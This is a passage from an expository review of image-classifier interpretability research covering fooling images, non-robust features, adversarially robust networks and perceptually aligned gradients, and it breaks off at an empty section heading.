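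Strides and pooling, covered in the previous section, can explain some of the high-frequency noise. Yosinski and colleagues proposed another cause, which depends on what the network has learned. Coarse patterns are much stronger than fine ones in natural photographs. In networks trained on ImageNet, the five first-layer edge filters tuned to the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five tuned to the finest. For both groups to influence a neuron in the next layer equally, its weights on the fine filters would have to be about 17 times larger. The gradient passes back through those same weights, so it would push fine patterns about 17 times harder.

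The researchers called this a tentative hypothesis that needed more study. If it is right, part of the static appears because the network amplifies faint detail. But strides and pooling also add fine texture, and a viewer usually can't tell how much came from each cause.

### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) studied how confident a network can be about a picture that looks like nothing recognisable. They used two classifiers, LeNet for handwritten digits and AlexNet for ImageNet photographs, and generated images by evolution and by gradient ascent. They had hoped the images would be recognisable, but most were not, and they called these fooling images.

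The evolutionary method needs no gradients. For every class, it keeps the image that has received the highest confidence so far. In each round it picks one of these images at random, mutates it and runs it through the network. The mutated image replaces the stored image for any class where it gets a higher confidence.

The researchers stored the images in two ways. The direct version stored each pixel as a separate set of numbers that started at random and mutated independently. The indirect version used a small network that took a pixel's coordinates and returned its colour, so one mutation could change the whole picture, and symmetrical or repeating designs arose easily. The median confidences below are across all classes.

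| Classifier | Version | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Even the weakest of these combinations, the direct version on AlexNet, produced images that the network classified with at least 99 per cent confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes.

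For gradient ascent on AlexNet, the team started from the average training image plus a little noise and raised the class probability to 99.99 per cent. These images were also mostly unrecognisable, and they did not look like either kind of evolved image. Adding a penalty on large pixel values made them easier to recognise but slightly lowered the network's confidence.

Looking at the images is enough to show that a standard network can assign a label with almost full confidence when people do not recognise the object in the image. High confidence therefore does not guarantee that the object is there. One clear example would prove this, and Nguyen and colleagues produced hundreds.

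It is harder to say why the images look the way they do. The same AlexNet gave static under one version of the search and bold, regular designs under the other. The static images began as static and their pixels mutated independently, so their look must come partly from the search. The gradient images have a different limitation, because their runs stopped at a confidence threshold, possibly long before the traces that Olah and his co-authors saw could have formed.

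The indirect images often contained something characteristic of the class, which was easier to find if you already knew the label. The starfish image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the baseball image had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one element. When the researchers removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They took this as a sign that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features more than the overall structure of objects.

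That conclusion probably goes too far. A year later, Yosinski and colleagues, a team that included the same three researchers, added image priors and obtained images of beetles with structure spanning more than 100 pixels. They argued that a network's weights encode a jaguar's spots and, to some extent, its four legs. If so, unconstrained optimisation can leave out features the network has learned, so a feature's absence from an image is poor evidence that the network hasn't learned it.

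Some of the fooling images also received the same top label from a second network. Two AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights agreed on the top label for 64 per cent of the images evolved on either one. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, agreed on 17 to 21 per cent, compared with the 0.1 per cent expected from picking among 1,000 classes at random. Both AlexNets gave at least 99 per cent confidence to the same label for only 6 per cent of the images.

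### Does the noise carry information?

If separately trained networks respond to the same strange patterns, the patterns may have come from the training photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) devised a way to test this without interpreting any pictures. Their procedure on CIFAR-10 was as follows.

1. Train a standard network on the ordinary training photographs.
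2. Choose a wrong class for each photograph.
3. Run 100 steps of projected gradient descent towards that class, with an L2 bound of 0.5.
4. Label the resulting image with the wrong class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
6. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

A perturbation of that length typically changes each value by about two brightness steps. People still see the original object, so every label in the new training set looks wrong to them.

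In one version, the wrong class was always the next one on CIFAR-10's list. "Dog" follows "deer", so every image labelled "dog" was a photograph of a deer with a faint perturbation, and the photographs of dogs were labelled "frog". A network that learned from the visible objects would classify real dogs as frogs and get almost everything wrong. The new network classified 43.7 per cent of the unaltered test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10 per cent. It gave the shifted answer, such as "frog" for a dog, only 16.2 per cent of the time.

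When the researchers chose the wrong class at random, accuracy rose to 63.3 per cent, compared with 95.3 per cent for ordinary training. Random labels make the visible objects useless but not misleading. In this version, however, a perturbation can also shift visible features very slightly towards the new label, and a network could learn from those shifts. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy. The next-class version avoids this problem because its visible features point strongly to the wrong answer.

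The team repeated the experiment on ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes. Accuracy was 87.9 per cent with random labels and 64.4 per cent with next-class labels, against 96.6 per cent for ordinary training. These figures are harder to interpret than the CIFAR-10 ones, though they look better, because the nine classes are very uneven and the CIFAR-10 classes are equal in size. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes involved. If the test set has the same proportions, a classifier that always answered "dog" would be right about 58 per cent of the time.

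A control experiment shows that not every adversarial perturbation has this effect. Ilyas and colleagues made the next-class perturbations with a robust network and trained a new network on the resulting images. The new network classified only 5.8 per cent of the unaltered photographs correctly and chose the next class 65.5 per cent of the time, because it had learned from the visible objects, as a person would.

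So some of the faint patterns that look like noise occur in ordinary photographs and help to predict the label. This is direct evidence against treating all of the static as cheating. The researchers also concluded that the image priors used in visualisation to make pictures easier to read can hide features that standard networks use.

However, this experiment used tiny perturbations. An L2 length of 0.5 is less than one hundredth of the diagonal of the box of valid CIFAR-10 images, and an unbounded run moves the image much farther.

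Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to the unbounded case. The team recorded the activations that a training photograph produced in the last hidden layer of a standard network. They then altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations, and gave the altered image the photograph's label. They clipped the pixels but set no norm bound, and 1,000 steps of length 0.1 were enough to cross the whole box of allowed pixel values.

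A new network trained on images that had started as other photographs correctly classified 87.7 per cent of the real test photographs. When the images started as random noise and the run was ten times longer, they did not come to resemble the photographs, but a network trained on them still classified 45.6 per cent of the test photographs correctly.

The objective here, matching a whole layer's response to a particular photograph, probably puts far more information into an image than the usual one of raising a single class score. But the result shows that an unrecognisable image made with no norm bound can still hold a good deal of usable information about its class, even if it looks like noise to a viewer.

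It is less clear what this information consists of. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people can see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, some of the static could be familiar parts in an unfamiliar form. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are useful more broadly. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. The relabelling experiment does not test that, since it uses one classifier to train another.

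Another possibility is that the new network merely inherits what the old one had learned, which researchers call distillation. Eric Wallace raised this in a discussion that the journal Distill organised around the paper. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had proposed all along that the new network inherits features. An inherited feature could help with new photographs only if it was already useful for classifying them. Distillation would not be a problem for someone who wants to understand the first network, because it would mean that the perturbations record what that network uses.

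### Perturbations that teach nothing

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that not every perturbation contains such features. Nakkiran looked for a weakness that only one CIFAR-10 network had. Each step of his attack pushed that network towards the wrong class while pushing ten others, trained from different random starts, towards the true class.

The attack fooled the network it targeted about 99 per cent of the time. With an L2 bound, only 1.7 per cent of these perturbations also fooled a freshly trained network, compared with 82.5 per cent for ordinary projected gradient descent. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, scored against the true labels and against the shifted ones.

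| Perturbations | Bound | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Ilyas and colleagues) | L2, 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary (Nakkiran) | L2, 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring (Nakkiran) | L2, 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary (Nakkiran) | L-infinity, 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring (Nakkiran) | L-infinity, 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new networks learned almost nothing about real photographs from the non-transferring perturbations. The first row is not directly comparable with the others, because Nakkiran used different bounds and only 10 steps. The comparisons within his own results are fair and striking.

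He also built an example in which the data has no fragile features to exploit. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with some pixel noise and 10 per cent of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand very large perturbations on this task. But a network trained until it had memorised nearly all 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation about a hundredth of the size the simple classifier could withstand. The same network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

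Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They said they had meant to claim only that useful non-robust features exist and account for at least part of the problem, not that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations fitted a trend in their own data, where a type of network learned less from perturbations that transferred less to it.

Their claim that the new networks rely more on non-robust features than on visible ones has weaker support. In their own experiment, non-robust features led by 43.7 to 16.2 per cent, but in Nakkiran's repetition with an L-infinity bound, the visible objects led by 40.4 to 23.7 per cent. The result seems to depend on how one makes the perturbations.

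Unbounded adversarial images probably use features rather than bugs, because the loop follows the ordinary gradient and does nothing to avoid shared features. More recent evidence also suggests this. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four extra copies of each attacked network from different random starts and measured how much each perturbation changed the copies' average output. They counted a perturbation as a bug if that output barely changed. A sizeable share of the successful weak attacks on standard networks were bugs, but beyond a certain strength, most successful attacks used non-robust features.

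The attacks all had L-infinity bounds, so extending this to unbounded images is an extrapolation. The measure also assumes that copies trained from different starting points learn much the same features, which the researchers say may not hold for some architectures and datasets. And because the copies share an architecture, the measure might count a quirk of that architecture as a feature of the data.

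Crawford and colleagues also found a simpler check, which was to flip the perturbed images or slightly crop, rotate or recolour them, as they had done with the training photographs. The network still gave images with ordinary perturbations their target label 95 per cent of the time, but it went back to the original label 86 per cent of the time when the perturbations were built by Nakkiran's method. Anyone who wants to interpret an unbounded image could first run this check and see whether a second network agrees about the class, since looking harder at the image can't replace either test.

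### Why one image cannot stand for a class

Even an image full of real features is only one of very many that the network would put in the same class. Different evolutionary runs by Nguyen and colleagues often produced quite different images for the same classes. They also added the fooling images to LeNet's training data as an eleventh class. After 15 rounds of retraining, evolution still found new images that the latest network classified as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence.

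Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, showed how crowded the space of images is with different classes. He looked for a single perturbation that would change the classification of many images at once, each to its own class chosen in advance. He set no norm bound and used Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, to lower the average loss over all the images. On a standard ResNet50 with 224-by-224 inputs, 200 steps were enough to move every image in batches of up to about 160 to its assigned class. The attack worked just as well on random noise as on photographs.

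Such a perturbation cannot be a picture of any one class, because adding the same pattern to different images makes the network classify one as class A and another as class B.

From these results, Fort estimated how many regions of confident classification surround each image. Suppose a random perturbation always moves an image into some confident region, and that with *C* classes the region has a 1 in *C* chance of being the right one. The chance of being right for *n* images at once is then 1 in *C*ⁿ, so at least *C*ⁿ regions must surround each image for a suitable perturbation to exist. With 1,000 classes and 100 images, this gives 10³⁰⁰. Fort writes his estimate more loosely, as 10 to a power on the order of 100. The calculation assumes that all classes are equally common and all images are independent. Neither is likely to be true of a real network, so the number is best taken as a sign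 that there are far too many regions to list.

The predicted class can also change with the strength of one fixed perturbation. Fort took a picture of an aeroplane and found a perturbation *P* that put it in class 111 when he added *P*, class 222 when he added 2*P*, and so on up to class 555 for 5*P*. When the raw perturbations are rescaled for display, *P* and 5*P* look identical, even though adding them to the picture leads the network to predict different classes.

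Fort searched for these directions on purpose, so they show what is possible, not what a typical run produces. He also found the opposite, a perturbation that made the network label a picture of a bird "nematode" at every strength from 1 to 60. The label lasted to about 160, well beyond the range he had optimised. One has to test a perturbation at several strengths to find out which case applies.

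Some of this instability appears without any attack. When Yosinski and colleagues pointed a webcam at scenes with none of the 1,000 ImageNet objects in view, the class probabilities fluctuated, often in response to camera noise alone. The class label may not be stable for images very unlike the training photographs.

Making several images for the same target helps a little. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, which did use image priors, a single optimised image suggested that a neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers added a term that pushed several images to differ, some had no eyes and one had curves running the other way. The images had mostly fur texture in common. Photographs that activated the neuron supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

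All the networks in these experiments are convolutional, and most of the results date from 2014 to 2019. Even Crawford and colleagues, working in 2026, used ResNets, a design from 2015. Fort notes, citing his own 2021 work, that adversarial perturbations also fool CLIP, which matches images with written descriptions. But this doesn't show what an unbounded image for such a model would look like.

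## The same procedure on adversarially trained networks

One way to find out whether the static comes from the optimisation loop or from the network is to keep the loop fixed and change the network. The usual comparison is between a standard network and a robust one of the same design. Adversarial training, which updates the weights on perturbed images, aims to solve this problem, where θ stands for the network's weights and *y* for an image's true label:

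minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖*d*‖ ≤ ε of loss(*x* + *d*, *y*; θ) ]

A network can do well on this objective only if it gives little weight to patterns that a change of size ε can reverse.

### Matched networks under large perturbations

Tsipras and colleagues used a toy dataset to predict that the two kinds of training would favour different features. They also compared networks on real images, using the handwritten digits of MNIST, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine broad classes. For each dataset they trained a standard network, one robust under the L2 norm, and one robust under the L-infinity norm.

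They then started from a test image and followed the gradient that raised the loss for its true class. This moved the image away from the correct class without targeting any particular wrong one. The bound on the perturbation was the same for the standard and robust networks, and usually much larger than the bound used in training. The table gives both bounds on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

| Dataset | L2, training | L2, images | L-infinity, training | L-infinity, images |
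|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1 | 40 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

The images produced using the standard networks looked like noisy versions of the originals. Those produced using the robust networks took on striking features of another class, and people could often mistake them for members of it. Even at the unaltered photographs, the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features, while the standard networks' gradients looked like noise. Gradually blending a photograph into the final image from a robust network also gave plausible intermediate pictures.

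The networks were much closer in ordinary accuracy than in robustness. The standard network, which produced the noisy pictures, classified 92.2 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 88.4 per cent for the network trained with an L2 bound of 0.314. Under attacks of that size, the figures were 8.8 and 68.7 per cent.

The optimization loop and the bound were the same for both kinds of network, so optimizing pixels directly doesn't inevitably produce static. The networks also had the same architecture, so strides and pooling can't be the whole cause, though adversarial training may well produce weights that suppress the patterns these layers add.

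The bounds on the perturbations are large but finite. The L2 bounds are about 8 to 14 per cent of the diagonal of the box of valid images, and the MNIST images for the L-infinity norm were made with the same bound as in training. The evidence consists of example pictures, with no count of how many looked like another class. Tsipras and colleagues called their work on the gradients exploratory.

The effect doesn't require adversarial training. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already compared several kinds of network, including some whose training penalised large gradients with respect to the pixels. The gradients of these networks looked more interpretable than those of ordinary networks, and repeating the gradient step many times greatly magnified the difference. Adversarially trained networks improved only slightly in that comparison.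 The paper made no quantitative claim about these differences, but they suggest that the effect comes from reduced sensitivity to changes in the pixels, which adversarial training is one way to achieve.

### Drawing and editing with one classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the loop as a general tool for making images. They trained one robust ResNet-50 per dataset, with an L2 bound of 3 for ImageNet and 3.5 for Restricted ImageNet, then produced all the images by taking gradient steps on the pixels. They added no image prior to the objective and showed randomly selected examples, so the good results are less likely to be exceptions.

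Tsipras and colleagues came very close to the unbounded case when they pushed photographs towards chosen classes. On Restricted ImageNet, they took 500 steps of length 1 and limited the distance from the original photograph to 300. If a 224-by-224 photograph has pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the farthest valid image is only about 296 away, so with pixel clipping the bound excludes almost nothing. The results still resembled the target classes, so for robust networks, readable pictures do not seem to depend on stopping the run early.

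Santurkar and colleagues needed varied starting points to generate new images, so they fitted a normal distribution to the training images of each class, drew a random sample from it and took 60 steps towards that class. For ImageNet, the steps had length 1 and the bound was 40. They fitted the distribution at a quarter of the full resolution, so the samples were blurry patches of colour.

These starting points act as a prior, even though the objective contains none. A sample for an animal usually photographed on grass would already be mostly green, with a lighter or darker area roughly where the animal tends to be. The generated images are therefore weaker evidence about the classifier than the pictures that started from photographs of something else.

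The researchers measured the generated images with the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The Inception Score is higher when a separate classifier labels the images confidently and the images cover many classes. FID compares the statistics of a network's activations on generated and real images, and lower is better. BigGAN was a leading image generator at the time.

| Measure | Robust classifier | BigGAN | Real training images |
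|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | 7.5 | 9.22 | 11.2 |
| Inception Score, ImageNet | 259.0 | 233.1 | 331.9 |
| FID, ImageNet | 36.0 | 7.4 | not given |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier had a better Inception Score than BigGAN but a far worse FID. Santurkar and colleagues reasonably argue that the classifier used to compute the Inception Score is likely to be overconfident about their samples, because these are in effect adversarial examples, which often transfer between networks. The FID is probably the better guide to realism here, and by that measure the images are much less realistic than BigGAN's.

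The same loop could edit images when a constraint was added. To fill in a missing patch, the optimiser raised the score of the true class while a penalty discouraged changes elsewhere. Some fills that differed from the original still looked plausible because they fitted the scene. To sharpen a low-resolution photograph, the optimiser raised the class score while staying within a small distance of the enlarged image. On Restricted ImageNet, this gave a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel error, of 21.53, against 21.30 for bicubic enlargement. The squared error was only about 5 per cent lower, but the pictures looked much sharper where they showed the object.

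All these measurements compare the robust classifier with other ways of making pictures. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) compares robust and standard classifiers on a related task. A diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step, can follow a classifier's gradient towards a chosen class. The paper reports that, with the same random seed and class label, guidance from a robust classifier produces better images than guidance from a standard one. This shows that robust gradients are more useful to a generator, but not what images either classifier would produce alone, because the diffusion model provides most of the natural appearance in both cases.

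### Are the features more human-like?

Tsipras and colleagues concluded that the representations of robust networks align better with human perception. They reasoned that people ignore small changes to pixels, and adversarial training forces a network to ignore them too. This shared insensitivity is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that a robust network classifies horses by the features a person would use.

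Santurkar and colleagues found a clear counterexample when they trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras and used them to turn one animal into the other. With an L2-robust classifier, the optimiser added or removed stripes. With an L-infinity-robust classifier trained on the same dataset, turning zebras into horses did not work as expected, apparently because the network associated "horse" with blue sky.

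The failed edit is arguably more informative than the successful ones because it exposed a shortcut that test accuracy could easily hide. It also shows that robustness does not determine which features a network learns. Both classifiers were robust and trained on the same photographs, but training them with different norms led the optimiser to produce different images.

The ImageNet model classified only 45 per cent of images correctly, yet the pictures generated from it showed recognisable features of many classes. A network can evidently contain enough information about a class to generate recognisable features of it and still fail to tell it from similar classes in most photographs.

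Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) raised a more basic objection in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*. They argued that a gradient picture can mean something to a person without accurately describing the network. Their examples were Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, two methods that modify the gradient to show which pixels mattered to a decision. Both give sharp pictures, but Nie and colleagues had shown in 2018 that they partly reconstruct the input image, whatever the network decided.

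The loop doesn't share that fault because it uses the true gradient, and changing the pixels along the gradient does raise the output. But the objection still applies to what a viewer concludes from the picture. An ostrich-like shape shows that the shape raises the "ostrich" score, but not that the network depends on it when classifying real ostriches.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether adversarial training makes gradients more accurate as well as more readable. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 at a range of attack strengths and ranked each image's pixels by the gradient of the loss. In the first test, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with a constant value, trained new networks on the altered images and measured how far accuracy fell. In the second, they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels instead. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall a lot in the first test and only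 a little in the second. They replaced between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels and compared the results with those of a random ranking.

Stronger adversarial training generally gave better rankings on both tests. The exception was the plain gradient of L2-trained networks, which improved on the first test but did not improve with stronger training when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed. It seems to have become better at finding the most important pixels but not at identifying unimportant ones. This exception matters here because most of the robust networks behind the pictures in this section had L2 training.

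So adversarial training probably does more than improve how gradients look. The evidence is indirect, because both tests measure whether the chosen pixels are useful to a newly trained network, which could rely on different features from the network that produced the ranking. The tests also use the gradient at ordinary photographs, while a long run of the procedure ends at images far from those. Accuracy on unaltered images fell almost steadily as the rankings improved, with the same exception.

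### Robustness to changes that leave the set of natural images

Natural images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images. Researchers often picture this part as a thin, curved surface, which they call the image manifold. Turning a dog's head slightly moves its photograph along the surface, while adding static moves the photograph off it.

Kim and colleagues proposed that adversarial training keeps gradients closer to this surface. They trained a generative model to compress and reconstruct images, and used the distance between an image and its reconstruction to estimate the image's distance from the surface. By this estimate, adversarial examples for robust networks were closer to the surface than those for standard networks, and stronger training brought them closer still. The perturbations had an L2 bound equivalent to 6 on the 0-to-1 scale, much larger than the equivalent of 0.8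 that the strongest of these CIFAR-10 networks had trained against. But this kind of generative model reproduces static poorly, so any noisy image will get a large distance. The robust networks' adversarial examples may have had smaller distances mainly because they were less noisy.

They also offered a geometric reason. Suppose the training images of two classes form two long, flat clouds, one above the other. Many boundaries separate the clouds, including strongly tilted ones. The shortest way across a tilted boundary leads out of the cloud into empty space, and the gradient points that way. Adversarial training removes the tilt because a tilted boundary passes too close to some of the points. The shortest way across then leads towards the other cloud. This happened in an experiment with two-dimensional data, but for real images it remained a conjecture.

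Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, turned the idea into a precise statement. At a point on the surface, split the gradient *g* into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it, *g*ₒff. Now add very small random noise that is equally strong in every direction, with variance σ². The output changes by about *g* · *u* for noise *u*, so its average squared change is σ²‖*g*‖². If only the noise at right angles to the surface remains, the average squared change is σ²‖*g*ₒff‖². The ratio of the two is

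‖*g*ₒff‖² / ‖*g*‖²

This ratio measures how much of the network's sensitivity is to changes that leave the surface, and it equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the surface. If the gradient has length 3 along the surface and 1 at right angles to it, the ratio is 1/(9 + 1), or 10 per cent. A network is therefore relatively insensitive to changes that leave the surface exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the surface.

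The equivalence alone doesn't explain why robust training should favour one direction over the other, since the penalties apply equally to all directions. Srinivas and colleagues argued that the asymmetry comes from the classification task. A network has to respond to some changes along the surface to distinguish a cat from a dog. Ignoring changes that leave the surface doesn't hurt its classification of the training images, because none of them lie there. Penalizing sensitivity in every direction should therefore remove the off-manifold sensitivity first.

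Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this account. They trained ResNet18 networks with several methods, including adversarial training, and varied the strength of each. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to random changes off the surface than along it. As the training became stronger, sensitivity off the surface fell while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. At still higher strengths, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

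The researchers measured how readable the gradients were by comparing them with those of a diffusion model, which show how to change an image to make it more probable. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell, so more robust networks do not always have more readable gradients. Networks trained on 64-by-64 ImageNet images showed the same decline when their training was too strong. Both the diffusion model and the similarity measure, which relies on AlexNet's activations, are stand-ins for human judgement. The researchers also acknowledged that they had no rigorous proof that robust training produces the asymmetry.

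This is the best available explanation of why the pictures look natural, and it also helps explain the blue sky. Srinivas and colleagues define the signal as the parts of an image that carry information about the label, and they proved that an ideal classifier's gradients highlight only the signal. If the horses in a dataset usually stand under a blue sky and the zebras don't, the sky is part of the signal. An ideal classifier for that dataset would use the sky, and its gradient would look natural while highlighting something a person would call background.

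The theorem covers only very small changes around natural images. A run that starts from noise or a plain grey image begins off the surface, where the theorem doesn't apply. But Santurkar and colleagues used robust networks to turn blurry colour patches into recognisable objects, so a similar result probably holds over a wider region.

### A readable network that was easy to fool

Even if robust networks give readable images, a network with readable images is not necessarily robust. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) took it as a working hypothesis that such a network is robust, and designed a classifier around this idea without adversarial training.

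The classifier receives each CIFAR image at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes added to each copy. Separate linear classifiers score the classes using the activations of several layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines these scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers. It then returns the third-highest value for each class, so an error in one layer can't determine the result by itself.

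Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that attacks on this model changed photographs in interpretable ways and generated recognisable images from scratch. Against a standard set of attacks with an L-infinity bound of 8/255, an ensemble of these models kept about 72 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. This was comparable to or better than the best adversarially trained models at the time.

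Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, explain why the images had seemed persuasive. An unbounded attack that started from a blank image and targeted the class "cat" produced cat-like features. This suggested that the gradients were good enough to attack with, so a failed attack would mean the model was really robust.

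That inference was wrong. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found sharp spikes that would stop an ordinary attack. Random noise in the model caused much of the spikiness, and CrossMax added to it. Zhang and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over many random draws and built their perturbations on a version of the model that replaced CrossMax with a simple mean, then tested the perturbations on the full model.

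| Attack, bound 8/255 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard set of attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Best combination of adapted attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These figures come from 100 test images per dataset and from models trained with the published code. Zhang and colleagues could not attack the larger and adversarially trained versions, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them.

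The first version of the re-evaluation also contained an error. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured the bound from the previous stage's output instead of from the original photograph. The perturbations could therefore grow with every stage, and they ended up ten times larger than the rules allowed. Fort found the bug. Zhang and colleagues corrected it, added results from a separate team and withdrew their original numbers. To prevent a repeat, they saved the finished images and checked them with an independent program. The defence did somewhat better than first reported, but the corrected attacks still defeated it on most images.

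The corrected result seems sound, and it shows that a readable unbounded image is not evidence of robustness. A long run can pass over small spikes in the loss that would trap a short one, so the gradient can lead to a cat over a large distance and still be useless for finding the nearest image the network misclassifies. Tsipras and colleagues took their own large perturbations as evidence that adversarial training does not merely hide the gradient. This result weakens that argument, though their networks may well be robust.

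The original hypothesis survives on a narrower reading. The hypothesis was that a model is robust if its attacks *typically* look interpretable, and only some of the successful small perturbations that Zhang and colleagues displayed looked interpretable. But testing this reading would require inspecting strong attacks within the small bound, so the unbounded images would no longer serve as a shortcut.

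The model's design may also explain why its images are readable. The gradient through the 4-by-4 copy can only change broad patches of the picture, so the optimiser produces strong coarse patterns whether or not the network is robust. Fort and Lakshminarayanan changed the optimisation by building a perturbation as a sum of components at several resolutions, and found that this makes it readable even for ordinary pretrained classifiers.

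Training networks to have interpretable gradients can still make them more robust, as Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) found in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. Even if this training improves robustness on average, a particular network with interpretable gradients may fail against a strong attack.

### Which network the picture describes

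Adversarial training produces a different network, with different weights and, as far as anyone can tell, different features, so the clearer pictures from a robust copy may not show what the standard network relies on. In the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, a new network learned to classify real photographs from a standard network's perturbations but not from a robust network's. That difference would be hard to explain if the two networks relied on the same features and differed only in how clearly those features appeared in the pictures.

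A stripe in the robust network's picture is thus evidence that stripes raise the robust network's "zebra" score. The standard network probably also responds to stripes to some extent, since they predict the label, but it may rely mainly on faint textures that the robust network was trained not to use. Anyone checking a standard network for a shortcut, such as the blue sky, has to test that network, because the robust copy could lack the shortcut or have a different one.

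The mismatch could be smaller if the adversarial training uses a low perturbation bound. *MAGIC* (2022) used a "quasi-robust" classifier trained this way, which kept high accuracy and could still generate images. Someone who needs readable pictures could therefore use such a classifier for the task itself and inspect the same network they rely on.

The robust networks in these comparisons date from 2017 to 2024, and most are ResNets or smaller convolutional networks. The comparisons don't include the strongest robust models of 2025 and 2026, so they don't show whether those models also give readable images. The account by Srinivas and colleagues suggests that this depends on how a model became robust. If it became insensitive to more off-manifold changes without losing accuracy, its images should look at least as natural as those from 2019. If it also became insensitive to real differences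 between classes, its images may look worse.

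## Changing the optimisation while keeping the network

To get a readable picture from a particular standard network, researchers have to keep its weights fixed and change how the optimiser searches for the image. Several groups have obtained recognisable pictures this way, but it is harder to tell how much of a picture comes from the network and how much from the constraint that made it readable.

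### From a free search to a search through photographs

*Feature Visualization* places the available methods on a range, according to how strongly they constrain the image. At one end the optimiser may change pixels freely, which on a standard network gives static. At the other end there is no optimisation, and researchers look through a dataset for the photographs that activate a neuron most. Three families of methods lie in between:

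- Frequency penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, either with an explicit penalty called total variation or by blurring the image at every step. They weaken real edges along with the noise.
- Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so a pattern builds up only if it still works after small movements.
- Learned priors confine the search to pictures that a separate model, such as an image generator, can produce.

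A photograph that activates a "dog's ear" neuron usually also shows the rest of the dog and some grass, so a viewer can't tell which of these the neuron responds to. Unconstrained optimisation avoids such misleading correlations, because adding grass doesn't raise the activation unless the neuron responds to grass. However, the resulting images are unlike any the network processes in use. Stronger constraints make the images more realistic but bring the correlations back. With a learned prior, it may also be unclear which parts of an image came from the network and which from the prior.

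One popular technique adjusts the waves of different spatial frequencies that add up to the image, rather than its pixels, and scales up the coarse waves. This is a form of preconditioning, which means changing the variables of a problem to make the search easier. Suppose each wave is scaled by one over its frequency. This factor applies once when the software computes the gradient and again when it draws the image, so with equally strong gradients, a raw gradient step moves a wave with 100 cycles across the picture 10,000 times less than a wave with one cycle. With Adam, which roughly evens out the step sizes, the ratio is closer to 100.

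With preconditioning, the optimiser can still reach every image it could reach before. Olah and his co-authors could not tell whether the technique only speeds up the search or also leads it to different maxima. Ordinary gradient steps kept improving the result as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that the usual run stops too early. But the preconditioner seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns when they switched off every other constraint. Their published pictures can't show which is true, because most of them combine preconditioning with random shifts, rotations of up to 5 degrees and scaling of up to 5 per cent, over 2,560 steps.

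### One perturbation for 256 photographs

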